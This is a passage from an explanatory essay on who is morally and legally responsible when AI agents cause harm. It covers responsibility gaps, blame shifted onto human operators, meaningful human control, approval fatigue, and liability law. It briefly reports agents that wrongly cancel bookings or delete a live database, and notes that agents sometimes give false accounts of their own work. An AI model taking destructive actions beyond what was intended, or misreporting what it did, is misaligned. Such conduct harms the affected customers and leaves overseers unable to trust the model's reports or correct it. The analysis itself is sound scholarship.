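5. Somebody ought to be responsible for the harm it does.

Such machines will therefore do some harm for which somebody ought to be responsible but nobody is. Matthias thought this responsibility gap would widen because society would not give up the machines.

Premise 5 separates a responsibility gap from an ordinary accident. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for the loss, but that isn't unjust, and society bears the cost.

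Premise 2 needs adjusting for today's agents. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) points out that an agent's underlying model normally stays fixed during use, so the agent does not learn on the job as the lifts did. Its developer still can't foresee every task, file and instruction it will meet. Premise 3 fits agents very well. Matthias remarks that if every machine could have a human expert to check it, nobody would need the machine.

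The weakest step may be inferring that nobody is responsible for an error because nobody could predict that particular error. A carmaker that knows one brake in a thousand will fail can't avoid blame just because it doesn't know which one. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer can know how often its lifts go wrong, but thinks such statistics don't help to assign responsibility, because they don't guarantee that any one trip will go well.

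### Is there a gap, and is it always bad?

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that existing practices can cope with AI, because holding people responsible has always been a flexible process. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Tigard's case as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap, so premises 2 and 3 do not rule everybody out. If we can't trace it to anyone, and machines are not fit to be blamed, nobody is a proper target of blame, so the demand for one is mistaken and premise 5 is false.

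Tracing works well in the booking case, where someone gave the agent the right to cancel and someone designed the prompt. The other half of the dilemma is less convincing, because a customer who arrives to find no room can reasonably object to a company organizing its work so that nobody would deserve blame, even though she may have to accept that nobody does.

Vallor and Vierkant question whether premise 1 identifies what is special about AI. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people also have limited knowledge of and control over their own behaviour. If those limits don't stop us holding one another responsible, similar limits on what we know about machines may not create a new kind of gap.

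Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps but denies that they are always bad, so he rejects premise 5 for tragic choices. In a tragic choice, obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may suffer for it and be blamed whichever option they choose. Passing the choice to another person only moves that burden, but a machine, as far as anyone knows, feels no distress. Danaher thinks machines can relieve people of the burden only if we stop insisting that somebody must be responsible for the outcome.

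Danaher considers an objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. On this view, hospital managers who let software divide up a budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the outcome is bad, as when two sides accept an arbitrator's ruling. He also thinks that people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices. But he concedes that companies might call a choice tragic to dodge responsibility, and wants them to justify the delegation openly before it happens.

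None of this would excuse the travel company. There is a right answer to whether two bookings are duplicates, and someone could have found it by looking at the email addresses. Danaher's argument would apply better if a storm had closed half the hotels in a city and an agent had to decide which stranded families got the last rooms.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the reverse problem, in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

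One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

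Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had left the vital reading out of the control room, and managers had known for weeks about the faulty pipe where the trouble began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A presidential commission called such problems systemic, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor if people had not failed.

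Operators don't always become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly when an accident is public at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. An employee whose name is on an approval would seem to have had that chance.

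Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage and official reports on a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does reveal a danger in the obvious remedy for a responsibility gap. A company that worries nobody will answer for its agent can appoint an overseer, who is then formally responsible. If she can't see what the agent is doing, the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

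### Meaningful human control

To avoid both problems, people need a kind of control that justifies holding them responsible. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on influences the system but may lack the information or options to control it. The paper instead sets two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

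A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

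The booking agent failed in the same way. The company wanted to cancel duplicates because no customer needs two rooms on the same night. If the agent had tracked that reason, it would have kept both bookings when they belonged to different people. Instead, it tracked surnames, which usually gave the right answer, as snow did.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. That person need not be the one operating the system. If a manager knew that the agent would invent its own test for duplicates and gave it cancellation rights anyway, responsibility traces back to her. If nobody at the company or the developer understood this, the agent also failed the tracing condition, and the remaining question is why they deployed it.

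Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. An agent could track the wishes of a manager who wants to overbook hotels, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under full human control can serve bad ends. The conditions for meaningful control also don't specify whose reasons should count when the company and its customers want different things.

### Setting limits and answering for them

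Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader who sets a "normative agenda" for the secretary agent that handles her correspondence. They see the agenda as a way to meet the tracking condition, because it puts her plans, values and duties into a form the agent can respond to.

The research leader needs an agenda because the harm may lie in a pattern of actions. Over a week, the agent might decline several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full slot. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She has a duty to supervise her students and would never have accepted this result, but she could not see it from any single refusal. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a sensible reason, until confidential work is circulating widely. If she had approved each message separately,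 she might have allowed them all.

Baum and colleagues don't expect her to foresee all this at the start. She may read the week's log and discover a commitment she had never written down.

In their view, this work is how she meets an obligation of her role. A supervisor who delegates her correspondence must guard against neglecting her students. If harm occurs, the fair question is whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she reviewed the agent's work often enough for the risks involved. It would be pointless to ask whether she foresaw the particular message, since she delegated to avoid looking at each one.

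Baum and colleagues call the resulting form of responsibility strict moral answerability. It is "strict" in the legal sense that it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. The neglected student is entitled to an explanation even if the research leader did everything right, and even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions. The leader might justify the refusals by showing that they were correct, or excuse them by showing that she could not reasonably have known they were wrong. She might also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it, or she might apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

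The philosopher David Shoemaker has argued that people can't be answerable for harm they had no chance to foresee, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues borrow a reply from Kiener, one of the team. Someone who has no such opportunity at the moment of harm may have had one earlier, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The reply works well for leaked manuscripts, which are an obvious risk of letting software handle confidential mail. It becomes less convincing as the "type" gets broader, because nearly any accident counts as foreseeable if the type is "something an agent might do wrong".

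Who must answer also depends on which of their four kinds of failure occurred.

| Failure | In the secretary example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out the duty to supervise students | The research leader |
| Translation | She writes the duty down, but the software can't put it into a form the agent can use | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent has a usable rule and breaks it | The developer |
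| Inspection | Nobody compares the week's refusals with the agenda | The research leader, or the developer if the logs are unreadable |

Sometimes an agent does harm even though none of these failures occurred. Nobody would be responsible on Matthias's account, but the research leader still owes an explanation on this one. Several people can also be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding the developer responsible leaves less responsibility for everyone else. They expect the practical difficulty to be that too many people owe an answer, and that someone has to decide who must answer first.

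### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Two research leaders might give their agents the same agenda, and only one of the agents might run into a case it left out. It seems unfair to treat the leaders differently. Baum and colleagues accept that their account doesn't remove this kind of luck, but only moves it from whether the agent happens to act well to whether the agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. They reply that bad luck doesn't put a leader at fault, since she can offer the excuse that she could not have anticipated the case. That excuse protects her from blame, but the two leaders are still not equal in practice, because nobody will ask the lucky one to explain an agenda that was just as incomplete.

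Baum and colleagues also take seriously the worry that agendas, logs and review meetings could create an illusion of control, since a company could produce all the documents without changing anything its agent does. They say that merely completing these steps does not fulfil the obligation, and that their requirements make a sham easier to recognise. For example, an agenda has to include reasons, and people must be able to compare the agent's conduct with it. But someone has to make that comparison, and a company that wants only the appearance of oversight has little reason to invite anyone to do so.

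Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-risk setting if it can't be made to follow an agenda or its work can't be made readable. They also admit that a person without enough time or support will fail at the task, however good the software is.

The account also covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. The paper says it needs further work before it can cover several people who share oversight, or an institution. The travel company is an institution, where one person set the agent's permissions and an employee answered its prompts. The account suggests that whoever set the permissions should answer for them, but it does not settle how responsible the employee is for her click.

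### Does clicking "approve" make a person responsible?

A click makes someone part of the cause of what follows, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and what else she could have done. The click may count differently in law. Three versions of the booking case show how much these facts matter.

Suppose the prompt states the agent's rule and warns that 11 of the 40 pairs have different email addresses and payment cards. The employee reads and understands this but approves anyway because she wants to go home. She could have refused and knew why she should, so she is to blame for the lost rooms. The developer and her manager may also have made mistakes, but those don't excuse her.

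In the second version, the prompt lists 40 names under the heading "duplicate bookings" but leaves out the rule and the email addresses. She reads every name and approves. She could have refused, but she knew of no reason to. Ignorance excuses her unless she ought to have done more to find out. She could have opened the individual bookings, which would have taken 20 minutes at 30 seconds a pair. If her manager had told her to do this and given her the time, she was careless. If the company expected an answer within seconds, most of the blame belongs with whoever designed the prompt or set the pace. She resembles the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted sensibly on a misleading instrument reading.

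She can still be asked what she saw and why she approved. It would be unfair to expect her to explain why the agent matched surnames or why it could cancel rooms, since she didn't decide either.

The third version is the hardest. The prompt contains the same clear warning about email addresses, but it is the hundredth prompt of the day. The other 99 were harmless, and she clicks without reading. She seems to meet both conditions, since the information was in front of her and she could have refused. But a person can have access to a fact and still be unable to take it in. Sterz and colleagues would say that she lacked self-control if the job would have worn down any normal person's attention. Whether that excuses her depends on how she came to stop reading.

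### Responsibility for becoming inattentive

A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain tracing, the idea that a person can be responsible for an act because of an earlier choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea instead, he would not be responsible, even though he would have driven just as badly.

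An overseer's inattention can resemble either case. If she starts a film in another window while she answers prompts, she has chosen her distraction and is responsible for what she misses in roughly the way the driver is. If she tries to concentrate but her mind goes dull after hours of identical requests, she is closer to the driver whose tea was drugged. The comparison is imperfect because attention fades gradually, and she may notice it fading. By the sixtieth prompt she might realise that she has stopped reading, and she could then take a break or tell her manager that her approvals are no longer reliable.

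Van den Hoven assigns pilots a similar duty. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have someone check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible even though he was helpless when the emergency came. The pilot also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed him, responsibility passes to them. An employee who reports that she can't keep up with the prompts has likewise met her duty. If her manager tells her to carry on, he is responsible for what she then misses.

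How much a person should have done also depends on what she would have risked by doing it. A user who runs an agent on his own computer can stop for the day whenever he likes, but an employee with a quota may risk her job by stopping. She may also never have heard of approval fatigue.

### The developer's share

Developers and employers are better placed than individual users to know the risk that users will miss harmful actions. Suppose an employee answers 100 approval prompts a day for 250 working days, and 1 prompt in 5,000 is for a harmful action. She will face about five of these a year. If she catches 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 or more prompts, she will miss nearly all five. She may do much better when her own customers are at stake. But even if she catches 60%, about the share of unwanted actions that Yan's participants blocked, she will miss about two.

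Nobody can predict which day she will miss one, but a developer who knows of such results can predict that people will miss some, and can change the design. By the usual conditions for responsibility, there is therefore a stronger case for holding the developer responsible than for holding the tired employee responsible. This is also the best answer to Matthias's dismissal of statistics. Knowing the failure rate does not let anyone stop a particular error, but it gives them a reason to take precautions, and they can be at fault if they take none.

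*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety leave operators and users to notice and control the risks, and so end up "laundering responsibility" for safety to them or to front-line developers. The paper draws on the study of industrial disasters, where investigators generally assume that operators acted in good faith on the information they had. This is a sensible starting point, but it can be wrong, as it was for the employee who approved 11 bad cancellations in order to go home.

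Developers have some reasonable defences. The travel company decides how many prompts one person must answer, and a developer may have warned it not to assign too many. Users also switch off safeguards that slow them down. And a developer can't be at fault for a weakness that no available design would avoid. This last defence is getting weaker for coding agents, because automated screening caught dangerous commands far more often than people did in Anthropic's test, so a developer who still relies on a long series of prompts should be able to explain why.

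The developer's fault doesn't by itself reduce the employee's. She has an excuse if the work exhausted her attention and she could do little about it, and she would have that excuse even if the developer had done nothing wrong. If she was watching a film instead, she and the developer may both be fully to blame.

### Could the agent itself be responsible?

According to *Instrumental Robots* (2020), most philosophers hold that only moral agents can be morally responsible and that current AI systems are not moral agents. Lasser-Chere and colleagues connect responsibility with the reactions it makes appropriate, such as resentment, which make sense only toward someone who can understand how their actions affect others. They take no position on whether AI systems have inner lives, but argue that behaviour that would indicate a mental state in a person is not reliable evidence of that state in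 an AI system. The confession by Replit's agent is therefore weak evidence of remorse.

Many writers also fear that blaming the agent would let people escape blame. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces the confusion about blame to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles. Medsker and Virmani argue that when an agent deletes a live database, its "decision" comes from permissions, training and a deployment that people chose. That is a good reason to look for the people responsible, but it doesn't prove that the agent bears no responsibility, since we hold adults responsible for their actions even though parents and teachers shaped their characters.

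A minority leave open the possibility that a machine could itself be responsible. According to Danaher, Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and the philosopher Christian List compares certain AI systems to group agents. We hold a company responsible for a decision even when no single employee made it, so perhaps we could treat an AI system the same way.

Defenders of this view would have to show that the booking agent can recognise a customer's claim to her room as a reason not to cancel, and that it would act on that reason in many different situations. They would also have to show that its explanations reflect what led it to act, since agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work. The comparison with companies helps their case less than it first appears to, because a company contains people who can understand a complaint, be moved by it and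 change how the company behaves, and it has money to make amends. A booking agent has no money of its own, and it is unclear whether blaming it would change anything that retraining would not.

Even if the minority were right, the travel company would still have to explain why it let the agent cancel rooms. An employer who gives a careless instruction is still responsible for it, even if the employee who followed it is responsible too.

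## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm?

A court can't order an AI agent to pay compensation, because an agent has no money and no legal standing. Anyone it harms has to claim against whoever used, deployed or built it. In the booking case, the stranded customers would probably have their best claim against the travel company. A claim against the agent's developer would be much harder to win, and they would have little reason to sue the employee who clicked "approve".

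The rules differ between countries and, in the United States, between states. There are still few court decisions about agents, so lawyers mostly reason from older law on software, employees and defective products.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A travel agent, for example, can bind a client to a hotel booking. The travel agent also owes the client duties, such as loyalty and care, and may have to pay compensation for breaking them. An AI agent can't owe duties or pay compensation, so it isn't an agent in this legal sense, however independently it works.

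US law treats software agents as tools. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent", but its drafters reasoned that people are responsible for what their tools do because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

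Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The required intention comes from the people who programmed and used them. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 7001. General rule of validity* (2010), using an electronic agent does not in itself invalidate a contract, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

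A company therefore can't escape a contract just because nobody approved it. The U.S. Code's *§ 7006. Definitions* defines an electronic agent to include software that acts wholly or partly without a person's review at the time. If an employee did approve a purchase, the seller has extra evidence that the company meant to buy.

UETA's special rule for mistakes rarely helps the user of an agent, because it covers only mistakes a person makes herself. Someone who orders 1,000 items from a company's software when she meant to order 100 can sometimes cancel if the software gave her no chance to correct the mistake. She must report the error promptly, deal with the goods as the company reasonably asks, and not have benefited from them. If her agent chose the wrong quantity, she would have to rely on her contract or the general law of mistake.

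### Unexpected actions and the UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the text that the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

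An optional article makes an exception for some unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose the travel company's agent agrees to pay $9,000 for a room that normally costs $90. The hotel could not hold the company to that price if the company could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept it, and the hotel knew or should have known this. Both conditions must be met. The 11 wrong cancellations would probably fail the second, because cancellations are ordinary and the hotels had no reason to suspect a mistake. The hotels could then treat the rooms as available and resell them.

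UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution from liability. Attribution establishes that the cancellations were the company's acts rather than the agent's. Other law determines what the company owes its customers and whether it can recover any of that from the agent's supplier.

### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerned a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

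In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The claim required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

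Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Many people remember the case for that argument, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes a news report that attributes the tribunal's phrase to the airline.

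The decision left several questions about liability unanswered. Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved generative AI. The airline relied on its contract terms but failed to supply them, so the tribunal never considered whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. The tribunal also did not consider the liability of the chatbot's supplier. The chatbot only gave advice, which Moffatt then acted on, whereas an agent might have bought the tickets itself.

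The ruling does not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions seem fair. The case carries little authority, but the tribunal applied such ordinary principles that another court could easily reach the same result.

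### What a claimant has to prove

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must show | Difficulty in the booking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever promised the service | A promise, a failure to keep it and a loss | The company's terms may limit what it promised |
| Negligence | User, deployer or developer | A duty of care, carelessness and harm that resulted from it | The customers lost only money |
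| Employer's liability | The careless employee's employer | An employee's negligence in the course of her work | The agent is not an employee |
| Product liability | Developer or manufacturer | A defect and harm that resulted from it | The customers lost only money |

A contract claim is often the simplest, because the claimant usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the travel company promised its customers a room, it broke that promise, no matter who thought of the surname rule. If it promised only to arrange a booking with the hotel, the customers may have to show that it didn't take reasonable care.

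In a negligence claim, a court asks what a reasonable person or company would have done. Here it would ask whether someone in the employee's job would have opened the individual bookings. It would also ask whether a sensible travel firm would have let an untested agent cancel rooms, and how much time the company gave her to check. The developer would be responsible for dangers it could have foreseen and prevented at reasonable cost.

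The standard of reasonable care changes with ordinary practice. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that care that seems reasonable today may look like negligence once industry standards are established. Replit now separates live databases from development databases, and Railway delays deletions. If most companies do the same, a company that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself.

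Another limit is that negligence law in many common-law countries rarely compensates purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. This matters a great deal for office agents. Moffatt could recover money because he was the airline's customer. The stranded travellers have the same kind of relationship with the travel company, but probably no such relationship with the agent's developer.

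### When the employer is liable

If the employee was careless, her employer would normally have to pay for the harm she caused at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, so the customers would have little reason to sue her personally.

Suppose she took every reasonable care and the agent still cancelled the wrong rooms. No employee would have been careless, so the company couldn't be liable for an employee's negligence. The agent can't be negligent in the legal sense, so customers suing in negligence would have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it. If a human clerk had carelessly made the same mistake, the company would have been liable without proof that it had been careless itself. Replacing the clerk with an agent could therefore weaken the customers' position.

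Customers can avoid this problem by suing for breach of contract, but a bystander can't. For example, a person falsely reported to the police by a company's agent has no contract with that company. A court or legislature could protect bystanders by treating an agent's mistake as if an employee had made it. The company would then have to pay whenever a human who did the same thing would have been careless.

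The ordinary law of agency can also apply to the company that supplies an AI system. In a case against Workday, which sells human resources software, a US court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. According to PYMNTS, the supplier could therefore be directly liable alongside the employers. The theory does not require treating software as a person, because Workday is a company and can owe legal duties. The ruling did not decide whether Workday discriminated.

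### Product liability and the new EU directive

Under product liability law, an injured person may be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US claimants to argue that agents were badly designed, lacked adequate safeguards or came without proper warnings. Florida's attorney general has already used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

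The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that an official correction changed the date from 9 December, which some guides still give.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Nohilly, *Transposition of Revised Product Liability Regime by 2026*). A claimant would struggle to prove this about an agent without seeing its code and records. The directive therefore gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in certain circumstances (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*). For instance, a court would presume a defect if the company failed to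 disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can then try to prove otherwise. The AI Act's requirements for human oversight might count as such rules once they apply.

Even so, the directive would barely help the stranded customers. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a European company that lost its customer database, as PocketOS did, couldn't use it either. Agents that cancel, buy, send and delete things at work will often cause harm the directive doesn't cover. The directive would matter more if an agent controlled a medical device or wiped someone's family photographs.

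Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new ones. This could affect many agents, since developers often replace an agent's model while keeping the product's name. Courts will probably have to decide whether a new model is a substantial change.

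### How far member states have got

The directive does not apply directly, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law. By September 2026, only three had done so and another twelve had draft legislation, according to Baird (2026). LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) lists the three as Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the countries with published bills. Hungary adopted its law on 16 December 2025, almost a year before the deadline (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*).

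In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Two people harmed by the same agent in neighbouring countries could therefore have different rights for a while.

National laws should eventually be very similar, because the directive mostly forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules. But LexBlog already reports differences where the directive leaves them a choice, such as on compensation for non-material damage. Businesses are uneasy about the presumptions, and the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply them.

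### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not at businesses that merely use an agent. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

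The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European who wants to sue a deployer for negligence therefore still depends on national law, and may have to prove how a careless decision about permissions led the agent to cause harm.

The withdrawal matters less to claimants who have a contract with the deployer, such as the travel company's customers, than to someone whose job application an agent wrongly rejected. The applicant has no contract with the employer and no injury or damaged property to claim for, although discrimination or data protection law may help.

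### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section as enacted, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), leaves them every other defence. They can still present evidence that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or organisation was partly at fault.

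The law was mainly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument, though it cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and the committee stressed that claimants still have to prove every element of their case.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of California's AB 316. They feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence relevant to foreseeability or to someone else's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

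The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A developer can't argue that it owes nothing because the booking agent came up with the surname rule by itself, but it could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen such a rule. That defence would at least have to address what the developer could have known and done, which is normally the issue in negligence law. PYMNTS's June 2026 overview describes AB 316 but cites no ruling that applies it.

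AB 316 is meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their AI. But a defendant who can't blame the machine has more reason to blame a person, and the law expressly leaves room for evidence about other people's fault. The easiest person to blame may be the employee who approved the agent's action. If courts accept that argument too readily, the law could shift more of the blame onto the people who supervise AI.

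### How much does an approval count?

Clicking "approve" matters most when the person who clicked is the one seeking compensation. Under California's general negligence rule, people are liable for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness caused it. Suppose a developer's careless design and a user's careless approval together destroy $50,000 worth of the user's data. If a court assigns 40% of the fault to the user, the user recovers $30,000.

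Someone else's approval doesn't reduce what an innocent victim is owed. The stranded customers approved nothing, so the employee's approval affects only how the other parties split the cost of compensating them. Similarly, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but the injured person's own fault can.

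Courts would also look at what the prompt showed. The employee was probably negligent if the prompt gave her a clear warning, but perhaps not if it hid the evidence and her employer expected a quick answer.

Fatigue is harder to assess. Courts normally judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and they may have little sympathy for someone who says she had stopped reading by the hundredth prompt. She might be legally negligent even though most of the moral blame belongs to whoever gave her a hundred prompts. But a court could also decide that no reasonable person would have stayed attentive at that pace, in which case her employer would be at fault.

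### Terms that make the user responsible for checking

A developer's terms can require users to review every action the agent takes. If the travel company accepted such a term, it could have trouble recovering its losses from the developer. The term wouldn't stop the company's customers from suing, because they never agreed to it. Frankfurt Kurnit writes that agreements between businesses and their suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may be sceptical when a party disclaims responsibility for an agent that it designed or controlled in practice.

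Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Utah's agreement with the companies behind Nolla bars the prescribing service from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI's outputs.

A review clause is weakest when nobody could comply with it. If an agent takes thousands of actions an hour, a user who has promised to check each one can't do so, and the developer knows it. A business customer might still lose, since courts often hold companies to bad bargains, but the clause would be poor evidence that the developer took reasonable care.

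### Can a prompt that people ignore be a design defect?

Product liability law has long expected manufacturers to allow for some carelessness. The maker of an industrial press knows that some workers will forget a sign telling them to keep their hands clear, so it may have to fit a guard. A claimant could argue that a permission prompt is more like the sign than the guard, and that an agent is defective if its main safeguard is a long series of prompts, because developers know that people stop reading after many harmless requests.

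In many US states, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a better design was practical. In cases involving coding agents, Anthropic's study would be useful evidence because automated screening caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A developer that relied on prompts alone would have to explain why it did not screen commands automatically or limit what the agent could delete.

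The developer could reply that the deployer set the pace or the user switched off a safeguard, and that Anthropic's testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. These are good answers if the developer offered better protection than prompts and its customers turned it off, but weaker if it offered only prompts.

Even a claimant who won this argument might recover nothing for lost bookings, because US product liability law, like the EU directive, often excludes purely financial loss. A claim is therefore most likely to succeed when an agent contributes to an injury or destroys someone's property.

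### A 2026 ruling on permission

A user's approval can't replace permission that an agent needs from someone else. The AI company Perplexity offered a shopping agent that logged into people's Amazon accounts, at their request, to browse and buy. In March 2026, a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. According to PYMNTS, the court found that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access. By June, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

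The injunction is a provisional order about access, so it does not determine who compensates people harmed by an agent. But it could affect many ordinary uses of agents. Someone who tells an agent to log into a website with her own password may assume that the decision is hers, but the court's reasoning suggests that the website's owner also has a say. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that this would let platforms block rival agents even when customers want to use them, which could reduce consumer choice and protect the platforms' advertising income.

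Frankfurt Kurnit expects harder cases when a customer's agent deals with a business's agent, or when one task passes through agents from several suppliers. Attribution rules would still identify whose act each step was, but they would help much less in deciding which step caused the loss.

### Who would pay for the 11 rooms?

Suppose each of the 11 customers spent $400 on another room, for a total of $4,400. If the travel company had promised them rooms, it would have to pay the whole amount for breach of contract. It could not avoid this by arguing that the agent, the employee or the developer was at fault.

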